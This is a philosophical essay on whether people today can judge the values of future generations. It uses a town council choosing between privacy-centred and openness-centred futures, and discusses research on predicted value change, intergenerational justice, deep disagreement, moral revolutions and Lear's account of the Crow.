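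The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a related point about another part of the research, in which participants said whether they would still have the same best friend and the same favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday. Berreby explained in a column on the website Big Think that a person can, without contradiction, expect to change and still answer "the same" to each question. If each of the five has an independent 30% chance of changing, "the same" is the best guess every time, yet the chance that at least one changes is 83%. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated something like this and asked another 1,163 people only how much they had changed or would change "as a person". People again expected less change than others remembered. This result makes the illusion more credible in general, but it is only weak evidence about values in particular.

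*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tested 155 American students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. It used a short version of Schwartz's list alongside measures of personality and, in the second group, knowledge. Averaged over all the measures, participants predicted much less change than the later tests recorded (an effect size of −0.72, which psychologists would call large or nearly so). They also remembered less change than the tests recorded (−0.51), whereas Jarrett had suspected that Quoidbach's participants might have exaggerated their past changes.

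However, the size of the error is uncertain. Molouki and colleagues measured actual change by comparing answers from two different days, so a student who was tired or careless on one of them appeared to have changed. The students gave their predictions and current ratings in one sitting, which leaves less room for such noise. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that this noise could be a large part of the measured change. Jarrett's point about direction also applies here, because Molouki and colleagues asked for single numbers too.

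On most measures, roughly as many students declined as improved, but few had predicted any decline. For values, "improvement" meant rating a value as more important, because a separate group of 100 people had said they would be pleased by such a change in nine of the ten values. So the students expected to move towards what people like them already admire. If the council's members think about the future in the same way, they will picture descendants who are more considerate and more respectful of privacy than themselves, not ones who have stopped caring about privacy.

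Such errors can affect what people do now. Quoidbach and colleagues asked some people what they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and asked others what they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years ago within the week. The first group would pay $129 on average, and the second $80. Jarrett noted that the comparison is not quite fair, because fans of the old band may have been disappointed by its later albums.

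### Predicting other people's values

Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans what they thought about nine topics, from abortion to mobile phones, and what they predicted other people would think in one to twenty years. Depending on the topic, 64% to 91% of participants expected their own view to gain ground. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91% thought more Americans would come to agree with them. Only 47% of those who wanted it to be harder to get predicted the same shift.

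In another of their studies, with 602 people, supporters of Donald Trump guessed that 49% of the participants supported him and that 57% would a year later. His opponents guessed 37% and expected a fall to 29%. At least one side was therefore wrong about the trend. Each side expected opinion to move toward its own view, even though participants could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts.

Rogers and colleagues found this tendency in several cultures, and most strongly when people regarded their view as objective. They suggest that people who think they see the world as it is expect others to discover the truth in time. If so, people imagine that future opinions will change in a shallow way, as others learn more facts and then reason as they themselves do. A councillor who thinks privacy is simply good would expect her great-grandchildren to notice this eventually, so she might dismiss the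 Open future as a phase.

Most of the nine topics were matters of policy or taste, so the results may not apply to ultimate values. But the tendency is still a reason for the council to distrust any forecast that people in the future will agree with the forecaster.

Researchers have had little success so far in forecasting the values of whole societies. *Predicting what future people value*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such forecasts are feasible. When a reader asked about progress, the essay's author pointed to early work by Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom, but conceded that nobody could say it had yielded "successful predictions". Modernisation theorists did make a testable prediction, that values would converge worldwide. On the questions Jackson and Medvedev examined, that prediction has failed so far, while Huntington's expectation of divisions along regional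 and religious lines has done better.

### Judging imagined and remembered societies

Psychologists have also studied what makes an imagined society attractive. In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues asked 595 people, across eight studies, to imagine society in 2050 after a change such as looser abortion laws, legal marijuana or success against climate change. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in areas such as crime, technology and people's character. According to the news site Raw Story (2013), people supported a reform if they expected it to make members of the future society warmer and more moral.

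According to *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, people in different cultures expect future societies to be more competent but less warm and benevolent. This expectation could make them wary of the future.

A councillor might well rate the residents of the Open future as warmer than her own neighbours, because they bring soup to the sick before anyone asks. She might also rate them as less moral, because they read each other's medical records. These ratings could help explain which plan she votes for, but she would be basing both on her own standards.

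People's judgements of past moral change may also be unreliable. *The illusion of moral decline* (2023) reports that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and have believed so for at least 70 years. Yet when pollsters asked people at different times how moral their contemporaries were, the ratings did not fall, so the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert conclude in the paper that the decline is an illusion.

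Their evidence counts strongly against a decline that each generation would have recognised by its own standards. It is weaker evidence about a change in the standards themselves, because each generation rated its contemporaries by the standards of its day. Someone in 1955 might have thought worse of a neighbour for getting divorced but not for beating his children, and someone in 2015 might have done the opposite, yet both could have given their neighbours the same overall rating.

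## How far can present judgement reach when the change is shallow?

People in 1955 and 2015 may have rated their neighbours by different standards, which makes their ratings hard to compare. When a change of values is shallow, the standards stay the same and only the circumstances differ, so people today can try to work out what they would think in the new circumstances.

### Carrying a principle forward

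In *Future of Values*, Virmajoki describes a way to extend present judgements to future circumstances. He adds a forecast to reflective equilibrium, the method of fitting principles and judgements to each other. A person takes a present judgement, finds the principle behind it, predicts the new circumstances and applies the principle to them. She then checks the result against her other judgements.

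Virmajoki's example is the preference for simple scientific explanations, which could fade once computers can handle complex models. Suppose an engineer has to tell a town by tomorrow how high its river will rise. A simple formula gives her an answer within an hour, usually to within 50 centimetres. A detailed model of the whole valley would be accurate to within 10 centimetres, but would take her a year to work through by hand. She prefers the formula on the principle that an explanation should help people cope with what matters to them. If a later computer could run the model in ten minutes, she would prefer the model on the same principle.

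She still has to check this result. Suppose she also thinks that other engineers should be able to find mistakes in her work. They can read the formula in a minute, but nobody could read through the model. She might add to her principle that people must be able to check an explanation, and accept the model only if they can test it another way, such as against records of past floods. Or she might realise that she wanted readable work only because reading was the one way to catch mistakes, and stop insisting on it.

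Virmajoki suggests two further uses of the method. A person can remove, add or replace a principle and trace the effect on the rest of her value system, or she can suppose that some of her judgements had changed and ask which principles would have to follow. Both are useful for exploring possible value systems, including very different ones. But someone who swaps one principle for another just to see what happens lacks the reason the engineer had for accepting her new verdict, which was that it followed from a principle she already held.

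The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a more ambitious reason for checking values against each other. According to Melnyk's *An Interpretation of Value Change* (2021), he thought that people can understand a value only in the context of other values, and that genuine values support one another. Applying this view to the dispute over climate policy, Melnyk sees a gradual reinterpretation in which existing values come to cover people's relation to the environment, though the dispute often looks like a clash between the values of older and younger people. If she is right, an older voter could follow much of the change by asking what his own idea of fairness implies, now that he knows who will suffer most from a warmer climate.

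### The debate about future people's tastes

In the 1970s, fears about pollution, population and dwindling resources led philosophers to ask what the living owe later generations. Part of the debate was about how anyone could act for the good of people two hundred years from now if nobody knows what those people will want.

In *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972), Martin Golding defined future generations as those with whom the living cannot expect to share a common life. Partridge (1981) adopts this definition in *What Do We Owe Posterity?* to set aside what parents owe their children. Golding tentatively argued that future generations have "presumptive rights". But according to Huang's *A Preliminary Report on the Idea of Justice between Generations* (1997), Golding also held that a person's claim on me gives them an entitlement only if they belong to my moral community. Future people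 belong to it if they share our social ideal, roughly our picture of a good life together.

Gaba (1999), in *Environmental Ethics and Our Moral Relationship to Future Generations*, quotes Golding's view that "our conception of the good life" is more likely to matter to generations close to ours than to distant ones. So the more remote a generation is, the less we know what to desire for it, and the weaker the case that we must promote its good.

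In *Justice and Future Generations*, Hubin complained that Golding's account leads to "an odd and undesirable form of relativism", though he did not pursue the point. The council's choice may show what is odd about it. Residents of the Guarded future would share the council's social ideal, so on Golding's account the council could owe them clean water. It might not owe clean water to residents of the Open future, who would not share that ideal, even though dirty water would make both groups equally ill.

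Daniel Callahan, whom Gaba also quotes, accepted that nobody can know the social ideal of future people, but recommended assuming that it will be fairly similar to ours, since "we have no special reason to think otherwise". We now have some reason to think otherwise, because Australians and Pakistanis moved in opposite directions within a few decades on how important it is for children to be obedient. At least one of the two countries would have been wrong to assume that its ideal of a good child would stay the same.

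Brian Barry (1977) and Gregory Kavka (1978) replied that we can know some of future people's needs, and some of what would harm them, without knowing their tastes. Barry agreed with Golding that we know less about people the further in the future they live. Huang reports that Barry was especially worried about the "ecological sleeper-effect", his term for an action that does no harm for hundreds of years and then causes a catastrophe. Huang gives fluorocarbons as a real case. They erode the ozone layer, which lets through more ultraviolet radiation and damages crops and human health. Barry concluded that if we have some idea of how our actions will affect future people's interests, it cannot be right to disregard those interests completely. This leaves open how much weight to give them.

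Kavka replied in an essay called *The Futurity Problem*, which the teaching site God and the Good Life reproduces in long extracts. He argued that we know "with a high degree of certainty" that future people will need enough food, air to breathe, space to move in and fuel for their machines. They will also have to satisfy these needs before they can satisfy most of their other desires. He concluded that we can promote their interests without knowing in detail what they will want, so our ignorance is no substantial reason to pay their interests less attention.

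He compared our position to that of a young adult thinking about retirement. The young adult can't know whether they will want to travel, volunteer or drink beer, but they can be confident that they will want good health, food, shelter and security for their family. It would be foolish of them to save nothing just because they don't yet know how they will want to spend their retirement.

Kavka concludes only that if we ought to make sacrifices for needy strangers alive today, we ought to make them for future strangers too. Partridge also compares future people with living ones, pointing out that we don't know the tastes of many living people either. A factory owner who poisons a river isn't excused by not knowing what the people downstream like to eat.

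Golding's claim about distance also needs qualifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that predictions do not lose certainty at a constant rate, and that some are more likely to be true of the further future. A prediction that a certain policy will have changed, or that a resource will have run out, is more likely to be true of 2300 than of next year. How far present judgement can reach therefore depends partly on what is being judged.

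In *Rights, Obligations and Future Generations*, Strole imagines that a government launches a satellite that will explode in two hundred years and kill many of the people then alive. That would violate their right to life, whatever else they believed or wanted. But he holds that obligations regarding a society's particular values, such as its guarantee of a lawyer in a criminal trial, extend only to the next generation. On this view, Golding is largely right about how future people should live together, and Barry and Kavka are right about what would injure them.

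### What basic needs leave undecided

The argument from basic needs is enough to rule out some plans. Suppose a third plan for the town would save money by burying industrial waste near the wells, where it would start to leak in eighty years. The council can reject this plan without asking whether the people drinking the water will love privacy or constant company. The council can also say that either future would be worse with poisoned wells than without them.

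But the council has to choose between the Guarded and the Open future, and both have clean water, enough food and sound roofs. A test that both futures pass cannot rank one above the other. It gives only a partial ordering, which ranks some futures below others but leaves many pairs unranked.

Kavka's analogy has the same limit. Money and good health are worth having in any of the young man's possible retirements, so he can save and exercise without choosing one. The council can likewise build good drains, which would suit either town. It can't be as neutral about the houses, because thick walls and separate entrances suit only one of the two ways of life. Even Kavka's list of needs isn't entirely neutral, since people who had given up machines wouldn't need fuel for them.

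Gaba further objects that even if people in the future will prefer clean air to polluted air, we cannot infer how much of anything else they would give up for it. Suppose neighbours in the Open future find sick people sooner, and this saves two lives a year. The council would then have a reason to prefer the Open future, because it meets a basic need better, but the council would still have to decide whether the lives saved are worth the loss of privacy. Many people today refuse to let strangers into their homes for a daily health check, even though such checks would probably save somebody.

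People who agree about which outcomes are harmful can also disagree about how much risk of them to accept. Gaba cites the fear, before the first test of an atomic bomb, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who helped run the American bomb programme, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending mankind. The physicist Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was extremely small, though not zero, and the test went ahead. Gaba expects people's willingness to take risks to vary with their wealth and social conditions, so future people might accept risks that we would refuse, or refuse risks that we would accept.

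The council would still have to compare ways of life if it aimed to leave its descendants as many opportunities as possible. Barry (1997) argues in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice* that we owe future people equal opportunity rather than satisfied preferences, since preferences can adapt to a damaged environment. According to Huang, Barry had written in 1978 that a generation may close off some opportunities if it creates others to make up for them. This makes sense for a generation that uses up its oil and develops another source of energy, because both can heat a house. But the Open future closes off the opportunity to be alone and creates the opportunity never to be lonely. To judge whether the second makes up for the first, the council would need to know how much each is worth, which it did not know to begin with.

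### How extrapolation goes wrong

The council might do better if, like the engineer, it carried forward its other principles as well as the few about basic needs. But this can give the wrong answer even if nobody's standards change.

The forecast may be wrong. Suppose the council thinks that residents should be able to get to the shops easily, expects more traffic, and covers the old market square with a car park. Fifty years later, trams and deliveries have replaced most of the cars. The residents wish they had the square back because they fully agree with the council's principle. Judgements about serious harms depend on forecasts too. Gaba notes that a buried carcinogen would do much less damage than we now expect if people learn to cure cancer, but that they may never do so.

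Better forecasting would not completely solve this problem, because people's values help to shape their circumstances, as Virmajoki argued about scenarios. Gaba quotes the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who wrote that what future people want is not an "independent fact beyond our influence, like the distance to the moon". Whether the town has trams in fifty years may depend on how much its residents come to care about quiet streets, and growing up on quiet streets may teach them to care. If the council builds for cars, the town's children may grow up thinking of traffic as normal. The council could adjust its forecast until the predicted circumstances and values were consistent with each other, but it might find one consistent forecast with trams and another with cars.

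A further difficulty arises when several principles fit the same present judgement. The council thinks that medical records should stay closed. One councillor says this is because people lose jobs and friends when others find out about their illnesses. Another says that everyone should decide who knows about their body. Both principles support the same rule today, so neither councillor has had reason to notice the difference. If in the future nobody lost a job or a friend through illness, the first principle would allow the town to open its records, but the second would still forbid it.

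The councillors can try to choose between the principles by testing them on other cases. They might imagine a nurse who reads a stranger's file out of curiosity, tells nobody and forgets it by the evening. If they think she wronged the stranger, the first principle does not explain why, which counts in favour of the second. But they may disagree about the nurse, or agree about her and then find a third principle that fits every case so far. The engineer could have the same trouble. If she valued simple explanations partly because she enjoyed understanding the river, and not just because she needed a quick answer, the complex model would not fully replace them, even on a faster computer.

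Even when people agree on the principles, changes in how they weigh them can make a future hard to judge. A councillor might reason, as Inglehart's hungry grandmother could, that safer and richer people will care less about one thing and more about another. This tells her the direction of the change but not its size. If she is certain only that the weight of privacy will fall from 0.6 to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, she can't say which town her reasoning favours, because the ranking of the two towns reversed when that weight fell below about 0.45. She may also underestimate the change, as people did in the studies of the end of history illusion, and judge the future by weights close to her present ones.

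Dworkin would tell the councillor to keep interpreting privacy and care in light of each other until they no longer conflict. Isaiah Berlin, whom Melnyk contrasts with Dworkin, thought that some genuine values conflict irreconcilably and that no governing principle settles such conflicts. Melnyk prefers Dworkin's view, partly because she thinks it explains gradual change better. Even if it does, explaining how people's understanding of privacy changed would not settle how much weight the councillor should give it. If Berlin is right, she could forecast the town's circumstances perfectly and know all her own principles, and still have to choose between privacy and care without a rule for doing so.

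## What goes wrong when the change is deep?

A councillor who cannot choose between privacy and care still understands both, and knows what would count as a reason for preferring one. She could still debate the choice with her great-grandchildren if their values had undergone only a shallow change. But after a deep change, they may judge by standards she rejects, praise their town in terms she has no equivalent for, or not see why her reasons should count at all.

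### Standards that support their own verdicts

The council asks whether residents could refuse what their neighbours do to them, and people in the Open future ask whether anyone in the town is left lonely, so each side's test favours its own town. If the council presents its result as evidence against the Open future, it assumes that being able to refuse is the right thing to test for, which the other side denies. The other side makes the same kind of assumption about loneliness.

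Ludwig Wittgenstein described a similar case in *On Certainty*. He imagined people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist, and asked whether calling them wrong would only be judging their practice by the standards of our own. They would have no reason to care that physicists make better predictions if they didn't judge advice by how well it predicts.

Because of this circularity, the council can't use the test to show that the test is better than its rival. The council may still be right, since a test can be good even if only people who already accept it find it convincing. An impartial visitor would not help much. She would bring her own test, and each side would probably trust her only as far as she agreed with it.

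### Disputes about what counts as a reason

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), Robert Fogelin explains why argument may fail in such cases. He begins with a man who chooses his route so that he can pick up the fish last. Somebody tells him to go to the supermarket last, or the ice cream will melt. The two can argue about this because they agree on many things that neither mentions, such as where the shops are and that nobody wants rotten fish. Fogelin calls an exchange normal when people share enough beliefs and preferences and agree on how to settle their differences. For example, two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up in the record book.

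A disagreement is deep, in Fogelin's sense, when it comes from a clash of framework propositions, the commitments that people take for granted while they argue about something else. Anger or stubbornness alone doesn't make a disagreement deep. In a deep disagreement, both sides may be consistent, precise and free of prejudice, and the dispute continues after they have corrected their mistakes and agreed on the facts. For example, two people can agree on when a fetus's heart starts to beat, and even that human life is sacred, and still disagree about abortion because they disagree about the moral status of the fetus.

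Fogelin's other main example is affirmative action quotas. Opponents argue that quotas benefit some people whom prejudice never harmed and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that white Americans directed their prejudice at black people as a group, so one group now has a claim against the other. Both sides could accept every statistic and still disagree, because opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. Fogelin sees no way to decide between these assumptions.

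Fogelin thinks that anyone who tries to make progress by bringing these hidden commitments into the open and arguing about them directly will find a whole system of beliefs, models and ways of acting that support one another. Suppose the council asks a resident of the Open future why nobody may turn a visitor away. She says only a sick person would refuse help, and describes people who lived alone for years and wept with relief when the neighbours finally came in. The council thinks the neighbours wore these people down. Each side's description of what happened depends on the rest of its outlook.

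Fogelin concludes that argument in such cases lacks the conditions it needs, and that people can only use persuasion. Andrew Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replies that there is "no cause for alarm". Larry Wright separates two claims in Fogelin's essay: that argument cannot resolve some disputes, and that no rational method can resolve them. The second does not follow from the first if people have other reasonable ways of changing their minds.

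The philosopher Richard Feldman argued that people can resolve deep disagreements much as they resolve everyday ones. For example, if neither side has the better evidence, both can suspend judgement. Leah Henderson (2020) objects that this is a rather weak sense of "resolve". She adds that Fogelin's argument can also be read as being about the common ground people need before they can argue at all. Suspending judgement would not help the council much, because it still has to decide what to build.

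### From scientific revolutions to moral ones

Fogelin's examples involve people alive at the same time. In 2024, the philosopher Benedict Lane argued that moral revolutions cause deep disagreement between people on either side of the change, including people who never meet. His argument builds on Kuhn's account of science. Scientists who share a paradigm share beliefs, methods and model solutions, so they largely agree on what counts as success. When a new paradigm replaces the old one, some of the tests of success change. Scientists trained in the new paradigm see the change as progress by their own tests, but scientists using the old tests had no reason to agree.

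Lane thinks morality is similar enough for the comparison to be useful. People learn a moral outlook through training, share it with their society and use it to recognise which cases matter. They also treat parts of it as beyond question. Lane quotes Bernard Williams's example of a man who, while discussing a business rival with colleagues, says that they could of course have the rival killed but should rule that out from the start. His colleagues would agree but still feel uneasy, because he should never have thought of it as an option.

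Lane accepts that moral societies have vaguer boundaries than scientific communities, which makes it hard to say that two whole moralities are incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. Klenk and colleagues point out that writers on moral revolutions use the term in different senses. It can mean that people with the new outlook cannot understand the old one, that the two outlooks are incompatible, or that the old outlook cannot justify the new one. Lane adapts three kinds of incommensurability from Kuhn.

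The first is perceptual. A councillor who watches a neighbour walk into somebody's bedroom sees an intrusion, while a resident of the Open future sees a visit. Each sees this immediately, without first observing a person walking and then applying a theory. Lane thinks this is why reformers so often call their opponents blind. But he stresses that moral perception takes training, and that people can try to see a situation differently, as they can with a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. A councillor who spent long enough in the Open future might learn to see both the intrusion and the visit.

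Conceptual incommensurability arises because a concept gets part of its meaning from other concepts. Michele Moody-Adams argues that people can only take in a new moral insight through concepts they already know, so moral progress always deepens their understanding of old concepts, such as justice. Lane agrees this happens in ordinary times, but thinks the whole network of concepts can shift in a revolution. He admits that it is somewhat arbitrary whether we call the results new concepts. The important question for the council is whether someone who understood care and privacy very well could use those concepts to work out what people in the Open future mean by "being known".

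Lane takes an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking. The explorer Alexander Mackenzie married a 14-year-old girl when he was 48, which met the legal and social standards of his time. People now see such a marriage as child abuse, a category that emerged in the second half of the twentieth century. Mackenzie's contemporaries could probably have understood the word "abuse", but they would have found it harder to see why anyone would put his marriage in the same class as beating a child.

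Practical incommensurability means that new practices come with new ways of justifying them. Lane cites Elizabeth Anderson's account of the abolition of the British slave trade. During the campaign, people revised their ideal of civilisation and came to think of workers as people who should enjoy its benefits, not merely as instruments for producing them. They then judged abolition partly by this revised ideal. If the council built the Open future, it could likewise expect residents to judge the result by standards they had acquired by living there.

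### Relativism, conversion and progress

Lane accepts that the reasons people can give for an outlook depend on that outlook, but he denies that this makes all outlooks equally good. People have bodies and needs, and they can find that life goes better under one set of concepts than another, even if they cannot justify the change in the old terms. They also take part in many practices, and one practice may give them grounds to criticise another. For example, a doctor in the Open future might notice that constant visiting spreads influenza.

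This is a good answer to anyone who infers from "we can't persuade them" that every way of life is acceptable. It would also count against a way of life that left people hungry. But it doesn't help much with the council's choice, because both towns meet basic needs and people in each would feel that their lives were going well. To say that life goes better in one town, we need an idea of what it means for a life to go well, and that idea may itself have changed.

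Critics accused Kuhn of turning scientific change into a kind of religious conversion. Lane argues that conversion in morality need not be irrational. He uses Kuhn's comparison with learning a language, in which a learner translates for a while and then at some point simply speaks. Everyone is taught many of their basic commitments, and we do not usually think this makes them irrational. Lane calls such changes "arational".

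The comparison is a fair defence of the converts, who may have made no mistake in reasoning. But the fact that somebody can come to share an outlook without being irrational is no evidence that the outlook is good. A child who learned to enjoy humiliating strangers would also have learned to see things in a new way, and might be just as fluent.

Lane distinguishes between wanting a theory of progress to guide what we do next and wanting to honour and protect an earlier change, such as the abolition of slavery. He thinks reasons that people can put into words matter more for the first purpose. He therefore considers it proper to apply our concept of child abuse to people who lacked it, and to say "never again".

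However, the council wants guidance about what to do next. People in the Open future could also honour a change, perhaps by burning an old lock on a yearly holiday, and call it "progress" in just the way Lane describes. Lane's account would explain why they used the word, but it would not give the council a reason it could act on.

### The Crow and the meaning of courage

Jonathan Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, wrote *Radical Hope* (2006) about people who had to go on living after their old standards were no longer useful and before they had new ones. The Crow, a Native American people of the western United States, lived by hunting buffalo and fought other tribes to defend their hunting grounds. Near the end of the nineteenth century, they gave up this life under pressure and moved to a reservation. Many years later, their chief, Plenty Coups, told a white friend that when the buffalo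 went away, the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened".

Charles Taylor, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 2007, explains what the Crow had lost. Honour depended on "counting coups", or performing certain brave deeds in battle. For example, a warrior would plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and had to hold that line or die. Once the tribes stopped fighting each other, a Crow man could not count coups, or even try and fail. Lear compares this with two ways of being unable to order a buffalo burger. A customer might learn that the restaurant has served the last buffalo, or restaurants might no longer exist, so that nothing anyone does could count as ordering.

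The Crow had understood courage through such deeds, and it was no longer clear to them what a brave person would do, or what it meant to be a warrior or a chief. One Crow woman said she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

Hubert Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objected that Lear wavers between a way of life becoming impossible and its becoming unintelligible. Someone who loses the person she loves still understands why she loved him, but someone who falls out of love may find it incomprehensible that she ever did. Dreyfus thinks both of Lear's restaurant cases show only impossibility, because either customer could miss the old days. By contrast, a devoted eater of buffalo burgers who became a crusading vegetarian might be unable to see why anyone would order one. Lear replied in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that cultural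 collapse threatens practical intelligibility, which people overlook when they frame the problem in terms of theoretical reason. Plenty Coups could still explain to a visitor what counting coups had been, but he could not use the idea to decide what to do.

Dreyfus's distinction helps in judging the Open future, whatever it implies about the Crow. If the residents missed privacy and couldn't have it, the council could treat their regret as a sign that something had gone wrong. If they found privacy unintelligible, they would feel no regret, even if they had lost just as much.

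### What radical hope can justify

Plenty Coups had once gone into the wilderness to seek guidance in a dream, as was customary among the Crow. He took the dream to mean that the old way of life would end, but that the Crow could survive if they learned from others, as the chickadee does in Crow tradition. He could not describe the life that would follow. Lear calls this hope radical because the people who have it "as yet lack the appropriate concepts" for the good they hope for.

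Plenty Coups also had reasons that anyone could understand. He allied the Crow with the United States against rival tribes because he thought nothing else could save their land. He urged young people to go to university so that white Americans could not use their knowledge to oppress the Crow. He led delegations to Washington that successfully lobbied to keep large territories. Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to say which of them was right, though Taylor thinks the book shows that Plenty Coups was more realistic.

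Plenty Coups fully understood the aim of keeping the land, so he could pursue it without radical hope. He needed that hope to believe that the Crow could do more on the land than stay alive. This seems reasonable for someone in his position, because the old life was gone whatever he did, and despair would have made the Crow less likely to find a new one.

The council is in a different position, because it can still keep the town's privacy. If it chose the Open future out of radical hope, it would give up a good it understands for one it can't describe. It could have the same hope about almost any future, including the one in which people gather in the square to humiliate strangers, so the hope gives it no reason to prefer one future to another. At most, the hope is a reason not to assume that a future has nothing good in it just because nobody can yet say what the good would be.

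A later event suggests how people might find words for such a good. The curator Nina Sanders, who is Crow, spent a year fighting over how the Field Museum in Chicago should present an exhibition of Crow art and history. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her that she had counted coups. In an interview titled *Radical Hope Retrospective*, from the University of Notre Dame, Lear says Plenty Coups could never have imagined this use of the phrase but would have understood it if he had lived to see it.

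Lear may be right, but if Plenty Coups had lived through that century, his own standards would probably have changed. Nader Chokr, in a review of *Radical Hope* (2007), asks whether the Crow survived only "by no longer being Crow in any recognizable and respectable way". People could disagree about whether the new use of "counting coups" is the old value in another form or a different value with the same name. To settle that, they would need to agree on what was essential to the old value, but the warriors who could have told them are dead.

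### Futures that nobody has thought of

The council can describe the Open future, at least roughly, but it may be unable even to think of some of the town's other possible futures. In *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future* (2022), Virmajoki draws on three debates about science to argue that futures researchers take the ability to imagine alternatives too much for granted.

One is about unconceived alternatives. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because they could think of no other that fitted the evidence so well, and that later scientists then found a very different one that also fitted it. Nobody who accepted Aristotle's mechanics had thought of Newton's, though the evidence then available supported both equally well. Stanford infers that today's theories probably also have good alternatives that nobody has thought of.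 Stathis Psillos objects that modern theories are better tested and more stable than those of the past, so past failures may be a poor guide. Stanford answers that specialisation and the way institutions fund research now make scientists less likely to explore radical alternatives.

Darrell Rowbottom extended the argument to other parts of science, including its values. But the inference is weaker for moral values. Newton's theory counted as a serious alternative because it fitted the evidence, and people do not agree on what could serve as evidence for a value system. History may therefore give us reason to expect values that nobody has thought of, but not to expect that they will be as good as ours.

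A second difficulty is that present knowledge limits the alternatives people imagine. Luca Tambolo noticed that when historians imagine how science might have gone differently, they check each step against what scientists now believe, so their stories tend to end up close to actual science. Virmajoki thinks that futures scenarios have a similar problem. If the council rejects every scenario in which people care about things that seem implausible to its members, it will be left with towns full of people much like those members.

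The third debate concerns "put up or shut up", the demand that nobody believe a successful alternative science is possible until somebody produces one. A sceptical councillor could apply the same demand to the Open future and refuse to believe in its special good until she saw people enjoying it. But the town would have to raise those people first, and by then it would have made its choice. Even then, she could refuse to believe what they told her about it. Virmajoki concludes only that what can happen is not limited to what people can conceive, and does not claim that every future, imaginable or not, is possible.

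### Understanding an outlook and assessing it

Danaher is more optimistic about imagination, because historians and anthropologists already learn to understand outlooks they don't share. He cites Owen Flanagan's comparison of Buddhist communities, which usually deny or play down the value of righteous anger, with Western liberal ones, which embrace it. A Western reader can learn why a Buddhist thinks anger at injustice does harm, and can predict fairly well what the Buddhist would say about a new case.

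But she could do all that and still not know whether he is right. The historian who learns to think like a believer in phlogiston can also judge the theory, because she knows modern chemistry and can test both against experiments. The Western reader has no such test for anger, only her own standards, which count in favour of anger at injustice, and his, which count against it.

Suppose a councillor lived in an experimental open street for five years and came to understand its outlook as well as the residents do. She might return able to describe both ways of life better than anyone else, and to correct some crude mistakes on each side. She could explain, for example, that people on the street do not feel watched. But if people in the two places value different things, understanding both ways of life would not show her which is better. Similarly, a bilingual person can tell us what a poem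 loses in translation, but not which version is better if speakers of the two languages value different things in a poem. And if the councillor came back preferring the street, her neighbours would wonder whether she had discovered that it was better or her values had simply changed.

### Could future people share no values with us?

If future people could differ from us in every value, we might have no common ground with them. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt that we could ever find such people. In work collected in *Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation* (1984), he argued that to interpret somebody's words, we have to assume that they are mostly right by our own standards. This is known as the principle of charity. If a speaker seemed wrong about nearly everything, we would have better reason to think that we had misunderstood him.

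The same reasoning applies to values. A visitor to a distant future might hear people use a word that she translates as "good". Her translation is probably right if they use it for a rescued child, a warm meal and an honest friend. But if they use it only for things that seem entirely pointless to her, she has little reason to think that it means "good". If people shared none of our values, we would have no grounds for saying that they valued anything.

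Davidson used this argument against conceptual schemes so different that nobody could translate between them. Chokr suggests that Lear may have to answer it, since Lear writes as though events had meaning only within a cultural scheme. But Lear's account doesn't require an untranslatable scheme. In a few pages, he explains counting coups to English readers who have never done it. The Crow lacked concepts for their future because nobody had formed them yet, but people could still learn and translate them later.

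Lear also shows a danger in interpreting people charitably. Readers can easily make "nothing happened" true by taking it to mean that Plenty Coups was depressed. Lear thinks they would then rely too much on their own sense of what is true, and would miss the more radical thing Plenty Coups might have meant. A council that interpreted its descendants too charitably could make the same mistake by hearing "being known" as just another name for friendship.

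If Davidson is right, the council can expect its descendants to share many of its values, perhaps including honesty and relief from pain. But people can agree on a great deal and still disagree deeply about one important thing, as the two sides do in Fogelin's example of abortion. Interpreting people also requires talking to them, and the council can't talk to descendants who do not exist yet, so it can't know which values they will share.

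### By degrees or all at once

Fogelin writes that argument becomes impossible "to the extent that" its context becomes less normal, which suggests that people lose the ability to judge each other's values gradually. The two towns' scores show how this could happen. Under the present weights, the Guarded future led by 1.6 points. If the value the council could not score has a weight of w, and the council divides the rest between privacy and care in the usual proportions, the Guarded future leads by 1.6(1 − w) on those two values. The unscored value could add at most 10w in the Open future's favor, if the Open future scored 10 on it and the Guarded future scored 0.

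The Guarded future is certain to score higher as long as 1.6(1 − w) is greater than 10w, or w is below about 0.14. Above that, the council cannot tell which future is better. If it compared the Guarded future with a town that was 6 points behind on familiar values, perhaps because of poisoned wells, it could be certain until w reached 0.375. The unknown value's influence grows gradually with its weight, but the council stops being able to rank a given pair of towns with certainty at a definite threshold. That threshold is higher when the towns differ more in ways the council understands. The council would still need some idea of how large w might be, which is hard to estimate for a value it has no concept of.

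A single change in method can make the comparison impossible. Peter Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin that some disagreements cannot be resolved rationally, but argues that they can concern a single proposition rather than a whole system of beliefs. Suppose people in the Open future differed from the council only in thinking that nobody may trade one person's loneliness against another person's comfort. They would reject every total in the council's calculation, however small the weight of any unknown value.

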